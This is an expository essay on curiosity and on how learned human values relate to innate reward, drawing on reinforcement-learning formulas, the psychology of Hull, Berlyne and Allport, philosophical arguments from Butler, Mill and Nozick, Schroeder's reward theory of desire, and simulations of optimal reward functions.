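# Curiosity, the wish to understand, and how learned human values relate to innate reward

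## What it means for a value to differ from an innate reward

Curiosity is the motive to obtain information or understanding for its own sake. It fits badly with the simple view that people and animals act to get food, safety, sex and comfort. Researchers still have no agreed definition of it. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the brain research and found growing agreement only that curious behaviour involves seeking or reacting to information and that it does not aim at completing some further task.

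Suppose a mathematician spends nine years on a problem about prime numbers. The answer has no practical use, her job doesn't depend on finding it, and perhaps thirty people would follow the proof. She may keep going because she wants the pleasure of insight, or an end to the irritation of not knowing. She may have learned at school that solving problems brought praise. Her brain may respond to new understanding much as it responds to sugar, with no learning needed. Or she may now care about the problem itself, whatever first drew her to it. Telling these explanations apart requires some terms, mostly from the study of learning.

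### Rewards, reward signals and values

The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, in *Reward* (2015), describes rewards by what they do, beginning with their role in learning, rather than in the everyday sense of a bonus for good work or something that makes a person happy. Learning needs something inside the animal as well as something outside it, so *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) separates the reward from the reward signal. The reward is an object or event, such as a mouthful of juice, and the reward signal is the internal response to it, which strengthens whatever behaviour or thought came just before.

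An innate reward, often called a primary reward, is an event that triggers the reward signal because of how the organism is made, without prior learning. Sweet tastes are a standard example. A secondary reward is an event that has become rewarding because the animal learned that it predicts an innate one. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2025) takes the example of a banana's yellow skin from earlier work on learning. The skin gives no nourishment, but an animal that has eaten bananas comes to respond to its colour.

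A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, and it can be wrong. Pober imagines a man who adored a certain chocolate bar as a child and buys one decades later. He expects a large reward and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but the bar tastes far too sweet and he gets no reward.

None of these definitions includes pleasure. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention*, a review of brain research, divides what people loosely call reward into three connected parts: the feeling of pleasure or disgust, the learning of associations, and motivation. The reward signal belongs to the learning part. Most rewards involve all three parts at once, but brain studies have partly separated wanting a thing from enjoying it. So the fact that something triggers the reward signal does not by itself show that people do it for pleasure.

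The word "value" also has an older use. If the mathematician values truth, she has a lasting concern for it that she acquired through experience and that guides her choices. This is a learned value. It might be just an entry in her value function, a standing prediction that truth will lead to reward. If so, it should follow the formula that describes how such predictions behave.

### How a forecast of reward rises and falls

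Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Neuroscientists use its mathematics to model animals. The central quantity is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward obtained or newly expected and the reward expected before:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the animal was in and s′ the situation that follows it. V(s) is the reward the animal expected from s onwards, r is the reward it obtained on the way, and V(s′) is the further reward it expects now. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than the same reward now. When δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and when it is negative they have gone worse. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* gives the rule by which the error corrects the estimate:

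V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The new estimate is the old one plus a fraction α of the error, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose a tone sounds, a drop of juice worth 1 follows, and the trial ends, so V(s′) is 0. The learning rate is 0.5 and the tone's value starts at 0. After three trials, the experimenter stops giving juice.

| Trial | Juice (r) | Tone's value before | Prediction error (δ) | Tone's value after |
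|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.22 |

The same formula explains how the tone itself becomes rewarding. If the tone comes without warning, the animal expects no reward just before it. After the third trial, the tone raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.875, which, with γ set to 1, produces a positive prediction error of 0.875. This error can strengthen whatever the animal did to bring on the tone, before any juice arrives.

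Recordings from monkeys show a similar shift. Pober recounts an experiment by Schultz and colleagues in which a blinking light meant that pressing the left of two levers would bring apple juice. Early in training, cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine became more active when the juice came. Later they responded to the light instead of the juice. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes the general pattern, in which these cells become more active when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond when it is fully predicted, and become less active when it is worse than predicted.

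A secondary reward fades when the reward behind it stops, but it need not fade when that reward only becomes rare. If juice follows the tone at random on one trial in ten, the tone's value fluctuates around an average of roughly 0.1 and does not fade away. Occasional praise from a colleague could sustain a learned liking for mathematics in the same way, so the mathematician's persistence on very little reward is weaker evidence than it seems that the liking is more than a secondary reward.

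### Hull's bodily needs and Berlyne's kinds of curiosity

The American psychologist Clark Hull built a general theory of motivation on innate and secondary rewards. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, every behaviour serves either a primary drive (hunger, thirst, sex, the avoidance of pain) or a derived drive acquired through learning. A primary drive comes from a physiological deficit. Correcting the deficit reduces the drive, and this reduction reinforces the behaviour that led to it. A neutral event that regularly accompanies the reduction then becomes a secondary reward. *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body* notes that the main reinforcer in Hull's theory was the reduction of the drive, not merely the attainment of pleasure. If Hull was right, the motivation behind the mathematician's nine years must derive from bodily needs, through however many learned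 associations.

Hull's theory had trouble explaining even eating. Singh and colleagues note that animals eagerly eat food that meets no apparent need, prefer some foods to others when they are not hungry, and work for electrical stimulation of the brain when they lack nothing. Exploration was a bigger problem for the theory. *On what motivates us*, a review of research on motivation, cites hungry rats that put up with painful shocks to explore a new place, and Harry Harlow's monkeys, which worked at puzzles for no outside reward. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* reports that some researchers tried to repair the theory by adding exploratory drives. But a drive to explore corresponds to no deficit in the body's tissues, and Hull's idea depended largely on such deficits.

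Singh and colleagues give two reasons to reject a reply that a defender of Hull could still make, that exploring becomes a secondary reward because it so often leads to food. First, children explore very soon after birth, before exploring could have led to food often enough to explain their eagerness. Second, in experiments the chance to explore stays rewarding without being paired again with an innate reward, whereas a tone loses its value when juice no longer follows it. These are good reasons, but they concern exploring in general. The first doesn't apply to a specific interest such as number theory, which people develop much later.

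Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, also doubted that hunger, thirst or fear could explain exploration, and he divided exploration into kinds. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) traces the scheme through his writings. In 1954 he separated perceptual curiosity, which a look or a sniff can relieve, from epistemic curiosity, which only knowledge relieves. In 1960 he separated specific from diversive exploration. Specific exploration aims to learn a particular thing, as when a reader turns the page to find out how a dark stain got on the wall. Diversive exploration aims to relieve boredom or raise stimulation, as when a traveller flicks through whatever magazine is on the table.

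Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article, describes one of his demonstrations that novelty attracts attention. He showed people two drawings of animals side by side, ten times. One drawing stayed the same and the other changed each time, and people spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing and more looking at the new ones. In the same article, he used "curiosity" only for the uncomfortable state that a lack of information produces, which leads to specific exploration. He thought diversive exploration had quite different motives, though later authors have written of "diversive curiosity."

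The line between perceptual and epistemic curiosity is not sharp either. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that a novel sight can leave a lasting memory, which might well count as knowledge, and that other animals acquire knowledge too. The scheme is still useful as a warning that a finding about rats in a new cage may not apply to the mathematician, whose curiosity is epistemic and specific.

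### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Writers on curiosity often call it an intrinsic motive, but they do not all mean the same thing. In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake rather than for a separate result. Philosophers make a similar distinction between desires. Pober distinguishes wanting something for its own sake (an intrinsic desire) from wanting it for the sake of something else (an instrumental desire).

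In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is one that the learner computes from its own state, such as its surprise or how fast its errors are falling. Extrinsic rewards are the gains and penalties that belong to the task. Singh and colleagues show that this distinction is different from the one between inside and outside the body. The appeal of food depends on hunger, which is inside the animal, and the appeal of a puzzle depends partly on the puzzle. They also distinguish intrinsic reward from secondary reward. In their framework, an intrinsic reward is a primary one, present from the start of the learner's life.

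In ethics, a thing has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, whether or not anybody wants it. This is different from being wanted for its own sake, because people can want worthless things for their own sake. Similarly, a programmer who rewards a robot for surprise has not shown that surprise is good.

### Four hypotheses about the wish to know

The possible explanations of the mathematician can now be stated more exactly.

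1. The wish to know is a wish for pleasure or relief. She wants a feeling, and knowledge is her way of getting it.
2. The wish to know is a learned means to other rewards. Knowledge has brought her food, praise, money or safety, and she has learned to expect more of them.
3. Gaining knowledge is an innate reward in its own right. It triggers the reward signal without having first predicted anything else.
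4. The wish to know is a learned value that no longer depends on the reward that formed it. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this kind of persistence functional autonomy.

Theories that treat curiosity as uncomfortable fit the first hypothesis. In the economist George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, as *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* summarises it, the gap between what people know and what they want to know causes discomfort, and closing it brings pleasure. Berlyne's early results were consistent with this theory. He showed people blurred pictures and let them press a key to change what they saw. A sharp version of the same picture seemed to work better as a reward than a sharp picture of something else. But the sharp version supplied the missing information and the relief together, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the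 viewers wanted.

In *Knowledge and surprise*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) defends a form of the third hypothesis. She takes curiosity to be a desire for knowledge for its own sake, not just as a means to other primary rewards such as nourishment. On her account, surprise acts as the reward, and a creature that seeks surprise gains knowledge because it learns by correcting its failed predictions.

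The hypotheses are compatible in some respects because they partly answer different questions. The pleasure hypothesis is about what a person ultimately wants, and the innate-reward hypothesis is about where a reward signal comes from. Both could be true of the same person. Singh and colleagues, for example, think evolution probably made exploring and discovering pleasant because these activities helped animals reproduce.

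Innate reward can also combine with learning. Singh and colleagues note that whatever predicts an intrinsically rewarding event can itself become rewarding. If insight is an innate reward, the mathematician may have come to love her blackboard, her notebooks and number theory because they so often led to insight. Her love would then continue after the prizes and praise stopped, and it would look just like Allport's functional autonomy. But it would still be a forecast of reward, and it would fade if number theory stopped giving her insights. To support the fourth hypothesis, an observer would have to find a concern that continues after the insights stop too. This is hard to do with a working mathematician, who has some small insights even in a bad year.

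The answer may also differ from case to case. Ady and colleagues describe a reader who finishes a gripping novel and goes back to the corner bookshop for another. As she reads more, she grows fonder of both reading and the shop. Her wish to learn how a plot ends may rest on something innate, while her fondness for the shop is clearly learned. Similarly, a general drive to explore may be innate, and a love of mathematics may be learned.

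### Fitness, reward and learned values

Reward is only loosely linked to fitness, which means reproductive success. An animal has no sense organ for its number of descendants. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* explains that genes give an animal sensors that turn certain features of the world into rewards, roughly the features that have affected fitness, but don't give it a separate reward for every need. For example, an animal short of a vitamin may have no innate taste for it, but can learn to associate a food that contains it with the better state its body is in some time after eating.

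Reward diverges from fitness over generations, while learned values can diverge from reward only within a single life. Singh and colleagues stress this difference in discussing the old dispute about why animals explore. Both sides could agree that cautious exploring helps animals survive. They disagreed about whether an animal explores because exploring had led to reward earlier in its own life, or because evolution made the motive innate.

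A person's motives can stop serving her reproductive fitness while her values still match an innate reward. Suppose the mathematician has no children because she spent her thirties on the problem. Her motives no longer serve her fitness, but she may still be following an innate reward exactly, if insight became rewarding because it helped her ancestors. Whether her values also differ from that reward depends on what she still cares about once the rewards are gone, and her childlessness isn't evidence either way.

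## Philosophical arguments about whether we want knowledge or the pleasure of having it

The idea that the mathematician works for pleasure or relief belongs to a broader doctrine, psychological hedonism, which holds that every intrinsic desire is for one's own pleasure or the avoidance of one's own pain. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics*, notes that the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill accepted it, while the later utilitarian Henry Sidgwick rejected it. The doctrine is about what motivates people, so a person could accept it without thinking that pleasure is the only good. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, thinks it most natural to read it as a claim of empirical psychology rather than a conceptual truth. On that reading, one person's intrinsic desire for anything other than their own pleasure or the avoidance of their own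 pain would refute it.

Curiosity seems to support the hedonist's view. A mathematician is delighted when she finally sees why a step in her proof works. Until then, not understanding it bothers her over dinner and keeps her awake. The hope of delight and the wish to stop being bothered both give her a reason to work, and she feels neither about questions she doesn't care about. If asked why she carries on, she will probably say that she enjoys it.

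Hedonism would also explain how someone can weigh a proof against a good dinner, since both would offer pleasure in different amounts. In *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, Crisp and Kringelbach (2017) report that the pleasure of lemonade feels to them much the same as the pleasure of music. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which food, sex, music and friends activated overlapping networks, and they know of no evidence for a separate network for intellectual pleasure. But people can use a common measure to compare things without that measure being what they want. A shopper can compare bread with books by price, even though she wants the bread to eat and the books to read.

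### Butler on food and stones

The English clergyman Joseph Butler gave the best-known argument against hedonism. In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), he distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections" for particular things, such as food, honour or the good of a friend. The glossary to a modern edition, *Five Sermons* (2010), includes what a person "is drawn to by curiosity" among these affections.

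Butler argued that a thing gives us pleasure only if we have an appetite for it. Without an appetite for food, eating would be no more enjoyable than swallowing a stone. Suppose a mathematician and her neighbour read the same page of a proof. She is thrilled and he is bored, because only she wanted to know how it came out. If her pleasure depends on her already wanting to know, it seems that pleasure can't be what she originally wanted.

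Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, think this conclusion doesn't follow. In *Unto Others* (1998) they accept that satisfying a desire for food can cause pleasure, but they point out that this leaves open what caused the desire for food. The hedonist can describe the mathematician's case as a longer sequence:

1. She wants pleasure.
2. She believes that understanding the proof will give her pleasure.
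3. She therefore wants to understand the proof.
4. She comes to understand it.
5. She feels pleasure.

Butler's argument covers only the last three steps. It shows that the mathematician wants to understand, but not that this desire is ultimate. The philosopher Brunero quotes the definition of an instrumental desire that Sober and Wilson use. A person wants M solely as a means to E if she wants M, wants E, and wants M only because she believes getting M will help her get E. The mathematician's desire to understand could meet all three conditions and still come before her pleasure.

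A defender of Butler might reply that the longer sequence is circular, because if understanding pleases only those who already want it, she could not have learned that it would please her before she wanted it. The hedonist can answer that some pleasures need no prior desire. A walker may enjoy the scent of violets without having hoped for it, and a baby may laugh when a toy jumps out of a box. Having enjoyed one surprise, the baby can want another. This answer works, but it requires that some kinds of finding out please people before they have learned to want them. The pleasure hypothesis therefore probably needs something like an innate reward to explain how curiosity begins.

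Tilley (2018) considers two replies to Sober, including a version of the argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Lord Kames, and rejects both. But he thinks Butler's argument is still useful because it blocks an inference that persuades many people that they intrinsically desire only pleasure. One might reason, for example, that people feel pleasure when they get what they want, so pleasure must be what they wanted. Butler shows that the pleasure could just as well come from satisfying a desire for something else.

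Butler also rejects a cruder argument for selfishness, which holds that a person always acts from self-love because her desires, and the pleasure of satisfying them, are her own. He replies that in this sense no creature could possibly act otherwise, and people would need new words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates his advantage from someone who runs into certain ruin for revenge or friendship. He is right. The mathematician's curiosity is her own, but that doesn't determine what she is curious about.

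He adds that a person with nothing but self-love would have nothing to enjoy, since happiness consists in satisfying particular desires. This does limited damage to hedonism, because a person who wants pleasure may have to pursue other things to get it. A mathematician who thinks only about her own delight will prove little, so if she wants delight, she should think about mathematics instead. Sober and Wilson therefore allow that a hedonist can desire many external things, provided that she ultimately desires them all for the sake of pleasure.

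### Mill and Allport on means that become ends

Mill saw that hedonists had to explain why people seem to want many things besides pleasure. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he gives the example of money, which is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles and which people want for what it buys. Yet some people come to care more about having money than spending it, and their desire for it keeps growing while their desires for the things it buys decline. Mill says that for these people money has changed from a means to happiness into a part of it. He gives the same account of virtue. People first value it because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and some then come to value it for itself.

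The account extends easily to knowledge. A girl learns mathematics for the praise, the praise makes it pleasant, and eventually a life without it would not seem happy to her. The account also resembles the modern theory of secondary reward, since money gets its appeal from its association with other good things.

Mill's view may no longer be hedonism. He says that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because the consciousness of having it is a pleasure, or because the consciousness of lacking it is a pain. If they want only the pleasure, virtue is still a means to it, but if they want virtue itself, pleasure is not the only thing they ultimately want. Mill tries to resolve this problem by saying that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. But then "people desire only what they find pleasant" becomes true by definition, and we can't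 use it to decide whether the mathematician wants the proof or the pleasure of having it.

One kind of hedonism says that people aim at their own future pleasure. Another says that they are moved by the pleasure they take now in the thought of an outcome, whatever it is. Leonard Katz, reviewing Timothy Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2005), credits the second kind to the philosopher Moritz Schlick and thinks it the better theory. On Schlick's view, the mathematician could aim only at the proof, as long as the thought of having it pleases her. This is more plausible than the claim that she is always seeking a feeling, but it gives up the thesis that all ultimate desires are for pleasure, because it makes pleasure part of the cause of her desire rather than its object.

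Gordon Allport described the same change from means to end but drew the opposite lesson from it. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argues against theories that trace every adult motive back to a few instincts or bodily needs. Allport thought adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, so any remaining bond is "historical, not functional." In one of his examples, a student takes a course because it is compulsory, pleases his parents, or meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. In another, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. Allport also says it is impossible to think that the chemist Louis Pasteur's devotion to research was rooted in concern for health, food, sleep or family, since he was oblivious of them all for long periods.

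These cases are good evidence against the view that adult motives still draw on hunger or the wish for approval, but weaker evidence that the motives have become independent of reward altogether. In the learning rule set out earlier, a forecast of reward changes only when experience corrects it. The sailor who became a banker no longer goes to sea, so he never has the disappointing voyage that would lower his forecast, and he could long for the sea for decades because it is badly out of date. Allport shows that the old reward has gone, but a new one may have replaced it. The student, for example, may be like the mathematician whose love of number theory outlasts the praise, with insights taking the place of his parents' approval.

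Allport's animal examples have a similar weakness. He cites rats that learned a habit when hungry and often performed it when full, and rats that kept using a long path for a time after learning a shorter one. In another experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many extra cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no irritation left. But a forecast of reward also fades gradually, and Allport notes that the experiment doesn't show whether the rats kept the habit permanently.

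The psychologist William McDougall had already raised a more serious problem for theories of this kind. If a means can become a motive, perfectly practised skills such as walking and dressing should become ever stronger motives, but they don't. Allport answers that only unfinished skills become motives. A child who is learning to walk does it for its own sake, while an adult walks to get somewhere. Lasting interests keep their force because nobody completes them; a scholar, for example, always has more problems to solve. As evidence, he cites experiments in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than finished ones and went back to them even against considerable opposition.

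This answer fits curiosity well, but it brings Allport closer to the theories he opposed. He calls lasting interests "recurrent sources of discontent," and the pleasure hypothesis predicts that people will work to relieve discontent. Mill comes close to Allport's view at the end of his own chapter. He admits that a person of firm character carries out his purposes without thinking of the pleasure they will bring, even when the pains come to outweigh it. Mill attributes this to habit, which begins in desire and can then continue without it.

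Another objection is that "functional autonomy" names the change without explaining it. For example, it leaves open why one student becomes absorbed in chemistry while another forgets it after the exam. Allport's point about unfinished tasks is only a partial answer, since both students leave most of chemistry unlearned. When critics asked for a physiological basis, he replied that the physiology of drives and conditioning was no better established. That was fair in 1937, but the theory of secondary reward now includes a formula for how quickly a learned motive should grow and fade. Allport offered nothing comparable, so it is hard to say what observation would count against his view.

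### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick devised a case that separates pleasure from the things people take pleasure in. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you, and they would feel exactly like the real thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his clearer version of 1989, in which you would connect for life and not remember connecting, and everyone else could connect too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would do it. Philosophers have mostly used the case against the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it, but it also bears on motivation. If people ultimately want only pleasure, and they believe the machine would give them more of it, they should connect.

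Several researchers have since put versions of the choice to real people. Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original version to marketing and philosophy students. Felipe De Brigard reversed it, asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive. Rowland asked people to choose between two lives that were equally pleasant.

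| Study | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Enter Nozick's 1974 machine | 84% refused |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Enter a machine, in a shortened version | 71% refused |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Take the pill | 53% favoured pleasure |
| De Brigard (2010) | Leave the machine, with no details of life outside | 54% would leave |
| De Brigard (2010) | Leave, to be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% would leave |
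| De Brigard (2010) | Leave, to be a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% would leave |
| Weijers (2014) | Choose for a stranger who has already spent half her time in a machine | 55% chose pleasure |
| Rowland (2017) | Choose for a stranger between two equally pleasant lives, one real | Over 90% chose the real one |

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. People who imagine that they already live in a machine are much more willing to stay in it than people who think they live in reality are to enter one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this with only the 13% figure from the prison version, which makes the effect look larger than it was. That figure mainly reflects people's wish to avoid prison, and if De Brigard divided his students evenly, it rests on three people out of 24. The other two versions are fairer tests,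 and about half would leave the machine in those. That is well below the 71% to 84% who refuse to enter, so where people start does seem to matter, but many would still give up a familiar life for a real one.

Even this difference may not be entirely due to bias. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that De Brigard's students would lose their existing relationships by leaving the machine. A person who stays to keep his friends, or what he takes to be his friends, has a reason beyond preferring the familiar.

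In Weijers's results, the share of people choosing reality fell by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the version about the stranger. He also tested versions in between, which allow a rough estimate of each change's effect. Removing distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break down, accounted for 16 points, choosing for someone else for 12, and neutralising the status quo for another 12. On these figures, status quo bias explains less than a third of the fall, and up to 45% of people still chose reality after all three changes. The split could depend on the order in which he made the changes, and the participants were students at one time and place.

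Many of the refusals were also poor evidence that people value reality. Of the people who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study, 34% ignored some condition of the story, and 9% said that coming out every two years, as the 1974 version requires, would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give. Some people mentioned their responsibilities to others. Philosophers were no more careful. Löhr (2018) found similar failures to imagine the story as described in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. Rowland's result avoids the status quo problem, but people had no option to say that the two lives were equally good.

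*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the explanation and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But even if De Brigard is right that people don't care about reality as such, this does little to support psychological hedonism. Someone who turns down a more pleasant life because he prefers the one he has isn't maximising his pleasure either. The hedonist must also claim, as the philosopher Matthew Silverstein did in 2000, that the refusal itself comes from a desire for pleasure. For example, people may refuse in order to avoid the distress they feel now at the thought of connecting, much as some people put off the dentist. This could well explain some refusals, but extending it to all of them requires assuming hidden motives for which there is little direct evidence.

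The machine is an imperfect test of curiosity. People may refuse it because they love their families or want to do some good in the world, not because they want knowledge. The mathematician might accept, since a theorem about primes is just as true inside the machine, and she could go on proving things there if it lets her think. A better test would be to offer her a drug that would make her completely convinced of, and delighted by, a wrong proof, with no chance of ever finding out. If she refuses, and not just because the thought of being fooled upsets her, then she wants her proofs to be correct as well as to enjoy believing that they are.

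### Schroeder's reward theory of desire

The arguments so far assume that we know what desire is, and concern what it aims at. Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and later with Nomy Arpaly, asks what a desire is. The three faces are desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder thinks the connection with reward is the essential one. In his theory, desiring something for its own sake consists in the brain's reward system treating it as a reward. "Reward" here has its technical sense, so it need not involve pleasure.

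Schroeder sets aside the other two faces of desire because a disposition to act isn't enough for a desire and pleasure isn't essential to one. On the first point, Pober recounts the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. On the second, Schroeder argues that in mild depression a person's pleasure fades more than her desires do. A depressed mathematician might feel almost nothing when a step works out and still care whether the theorem is true.

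On this theory, the mathematician desires understanding for its own sake if realising that she understands why a theorem holds contributes to a reward signal by itself, and not because she associates it with praise or money. She need not want the signal, or the pleasure that may follow it. She might want the truth about primes just as another person wants to do his duty. He will feel a little better when he sees signs that he is doing it, but this feeling is an effect of his desire and not its object.

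So Schroeder can agree with Butler that people desire knowledge itself, while denying that such a desire could exist apart from the reward system. The theory also allows for Mill's miser. If money once triggered the reward signal only through its link with food and comfort, and now triggers it without that link, then the miser has acquired an intrinsic desire for money. The theory rules out by definition an intrinsic desire for something that doesn't trigger the signal, so it cannot be evidence that people have no such concerns.

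The reward system computes both the reward it expects and the reward it receives. Schroeder identifies desires with its disposition to respond to rewards received, which Pober thinks is the wrong part of the system. Pober imagines Marge, who finds the idea of frog legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On Schroeder's theory, she wanted frog legs, or something they turned out to be, all along. It seems more natural to say she acquired the desire when she tasted them. Pober also argues that a desire has to move a person to act before she gets what she wants, and the response to a received reward comes too late for that. He therefore identifies desiring something with the reward system's expectation that it will be rewarding.

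Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it on the grounds that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that a desire can involve a representation of how things will be without being a belief. His timing argument seems stronger, and it matters for curiosity. A reader who hurries to the end of a detective novel and finds the solution disappointing surely did want to know it. Pober's theory directly implies this, whereas Schroeder would have to say that she wanted something else, perhaps a clever solution, and wrongly believed that this book would provide it.

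Katz raises several other objections in the review, including that Schroeder conflates the ordinary and technical senses of "reward." An ordinary reward changes a person's behaviour because she expects more of the same, while a reward in the technical sense can change it without her awareness. Schroeder argues that the science of reward will reveal what desire is, because a reward in the ordinary sense is something a person desires. This argument works only if the two senses refer to the same thing.

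Another objection concerns desires that come and go. Because hunger varies, Schroeder treats a desire for food as a means to a standing desire to keep the body's levels of sugar and salt steady. Katz finds it a stretch to say that steady levels are all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. Specific curiosity raises a similar difficulty, since a mystery reader's wish to know who the murderer is ends once the book reveals it. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that this wish is only an instance of a standing desire to understand things, but many people who badly want to know who did it have no great wish to understand things in general.

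Katz also doubts the neuroscience. Schroeder places all pleasure in one part of the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain's hemispheres, but Katz finds that the cited studies don't support this. The dopamine signal Schroeder relies on also responds to novelty and uncertainty, and about 14% of the cells that produce it respond to unpleasant events such as pain. If an event can trigger the signal just by being new, either the animal desires novelty or the signal does more than mark rewards, and it isn't obvious which. Schroeder also separates pleasure from reward, partly because he thinks pleasure is always conscious, while learning from reward often isn't. The essay *Pleasure and Desire* rejects this assumption about pleasure and counts the brain's response to signals from the gut about sugar and fat as unconscious pleasure. A hedonist who accepts that can answer one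 of Schroeder's arguments, but her theory becomes harder to check, since people could be pursuing pleasures they never feel.

### What argument alone can settle

These arguments don't rule out any of the four hypotheses, but they change what each must include. The pleasure hypothesis must include more than the claim that knowledge feels good, since both sides accept that. It predicts that people will stop wanting an answer if they can get the same feeling or relief without it. People who ask for a diagnosis they expect to be terrible are a possible counterexample, but only if the bad news is at least as bad for them as not knowing.

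We can't tell by argument whether curiosity is innate or learned. Mill and Allport describe how something wanted as a means could come to be wanted for its own sake, but that isn't evidence that the mathematician's curiosity developed this way. The hedonist replies to Butler that some discoveries please us without any prior desire. That claim can also be tested, for instance in very young children.

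The idea of a learned value that no longer depends on reward contains two claims. The first is that a concern can outlast the particular reward that formed it, as when the student no longer cares about pleasing his parents. Schroeder, Mill and Allport can all accept this, and it probably happens often. The second is that a concern can keep guiding choices when its object no longer triggers the reward signal and the person doesn't expect it to. Schroeder would not call this an intrinsic desire, but it could still happen. The sailor's longing isn't an example, because he stays ashore and his expectation of reward is never corrected. A clear example would be someone who keeps going back to sea despite finding nothing rewarding there each time.

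## Why evolution would reward exploring: theory and simulations

The pleasure hypothesis and the innate-reward hypothesis can both be true only if some kinds of finding out are rewarding before anyone has learned to want them. It isn't obvious why animals would evolve this way, because exploring uses energy, exposes them to predators and often turns up nothing. Genes that promote exploring should spread only if it raises fitness overall.

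Natural selection acts on fitness, but an animal learns from reward, within a single life. A reward signal that responds only to births would be the simplest way to connect the two, but an animal would learn little from it. A Pacific salmon breeds once and then dies, so the reward would come too late for the fish to use the lesson. A bear would do slightly better, but her first cub arrives after years of decisions about where to walk and what to eat, and she couldn't tell from one reward which of them mattered. A reward for eating, by contrast, gives her feedback every day.

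Singh and colleagues cite a related argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. A creature would do best by caring only about its number of descendants if it fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world. Without that understanding, it does better if it also cares about intermediate things such as eating and sex.

A programmer can avoid part of the bear's problem. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding simulated agents, programs that act in an artificial world, directly for the survival of their genes. In one version, an agent's reward is the sum of every living related genotype's similarity to its own, so a relative with half the same genes adds 0.5. The computer can supply this total at every step, but no animal could get it from its surroundings.

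### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the problem as two searches, one inside the other. During its life, a learner searches for behaviour that brings reward. Across many lives, selection searches for a good reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each event gives. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner attains the highest expected fitness:

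r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a whole life and F(h) is the fitness achieved in that life. E is the average over the environments the learner might be in and over the chance events in each life. The maximum is over all the reward functions the learner could have.

The candidate reward functions include one that copies fitness, for example by giving 1 point per child. The optimal reward function is by definition the best candidate, so it can't do worse than this copy. Whether it does better depends on the learner as well as the world. A learner rewarded only for fitness would eventually do as well as any other if it had a long enough life, an unchanging environment and a method of learning sure to find the best behaviour, but real animals have none of these.

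The first simulation in the 2009 paper places an agent in a 6 by 6 grid, which walls divide into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Over lives of 75,000 steps, the best of 3,240 reward functions gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward function that beat the best copy of fitness penalised thirst. Fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two rewards above, and agents with a strong enough incentive to avoid thirst spent too little time eating.

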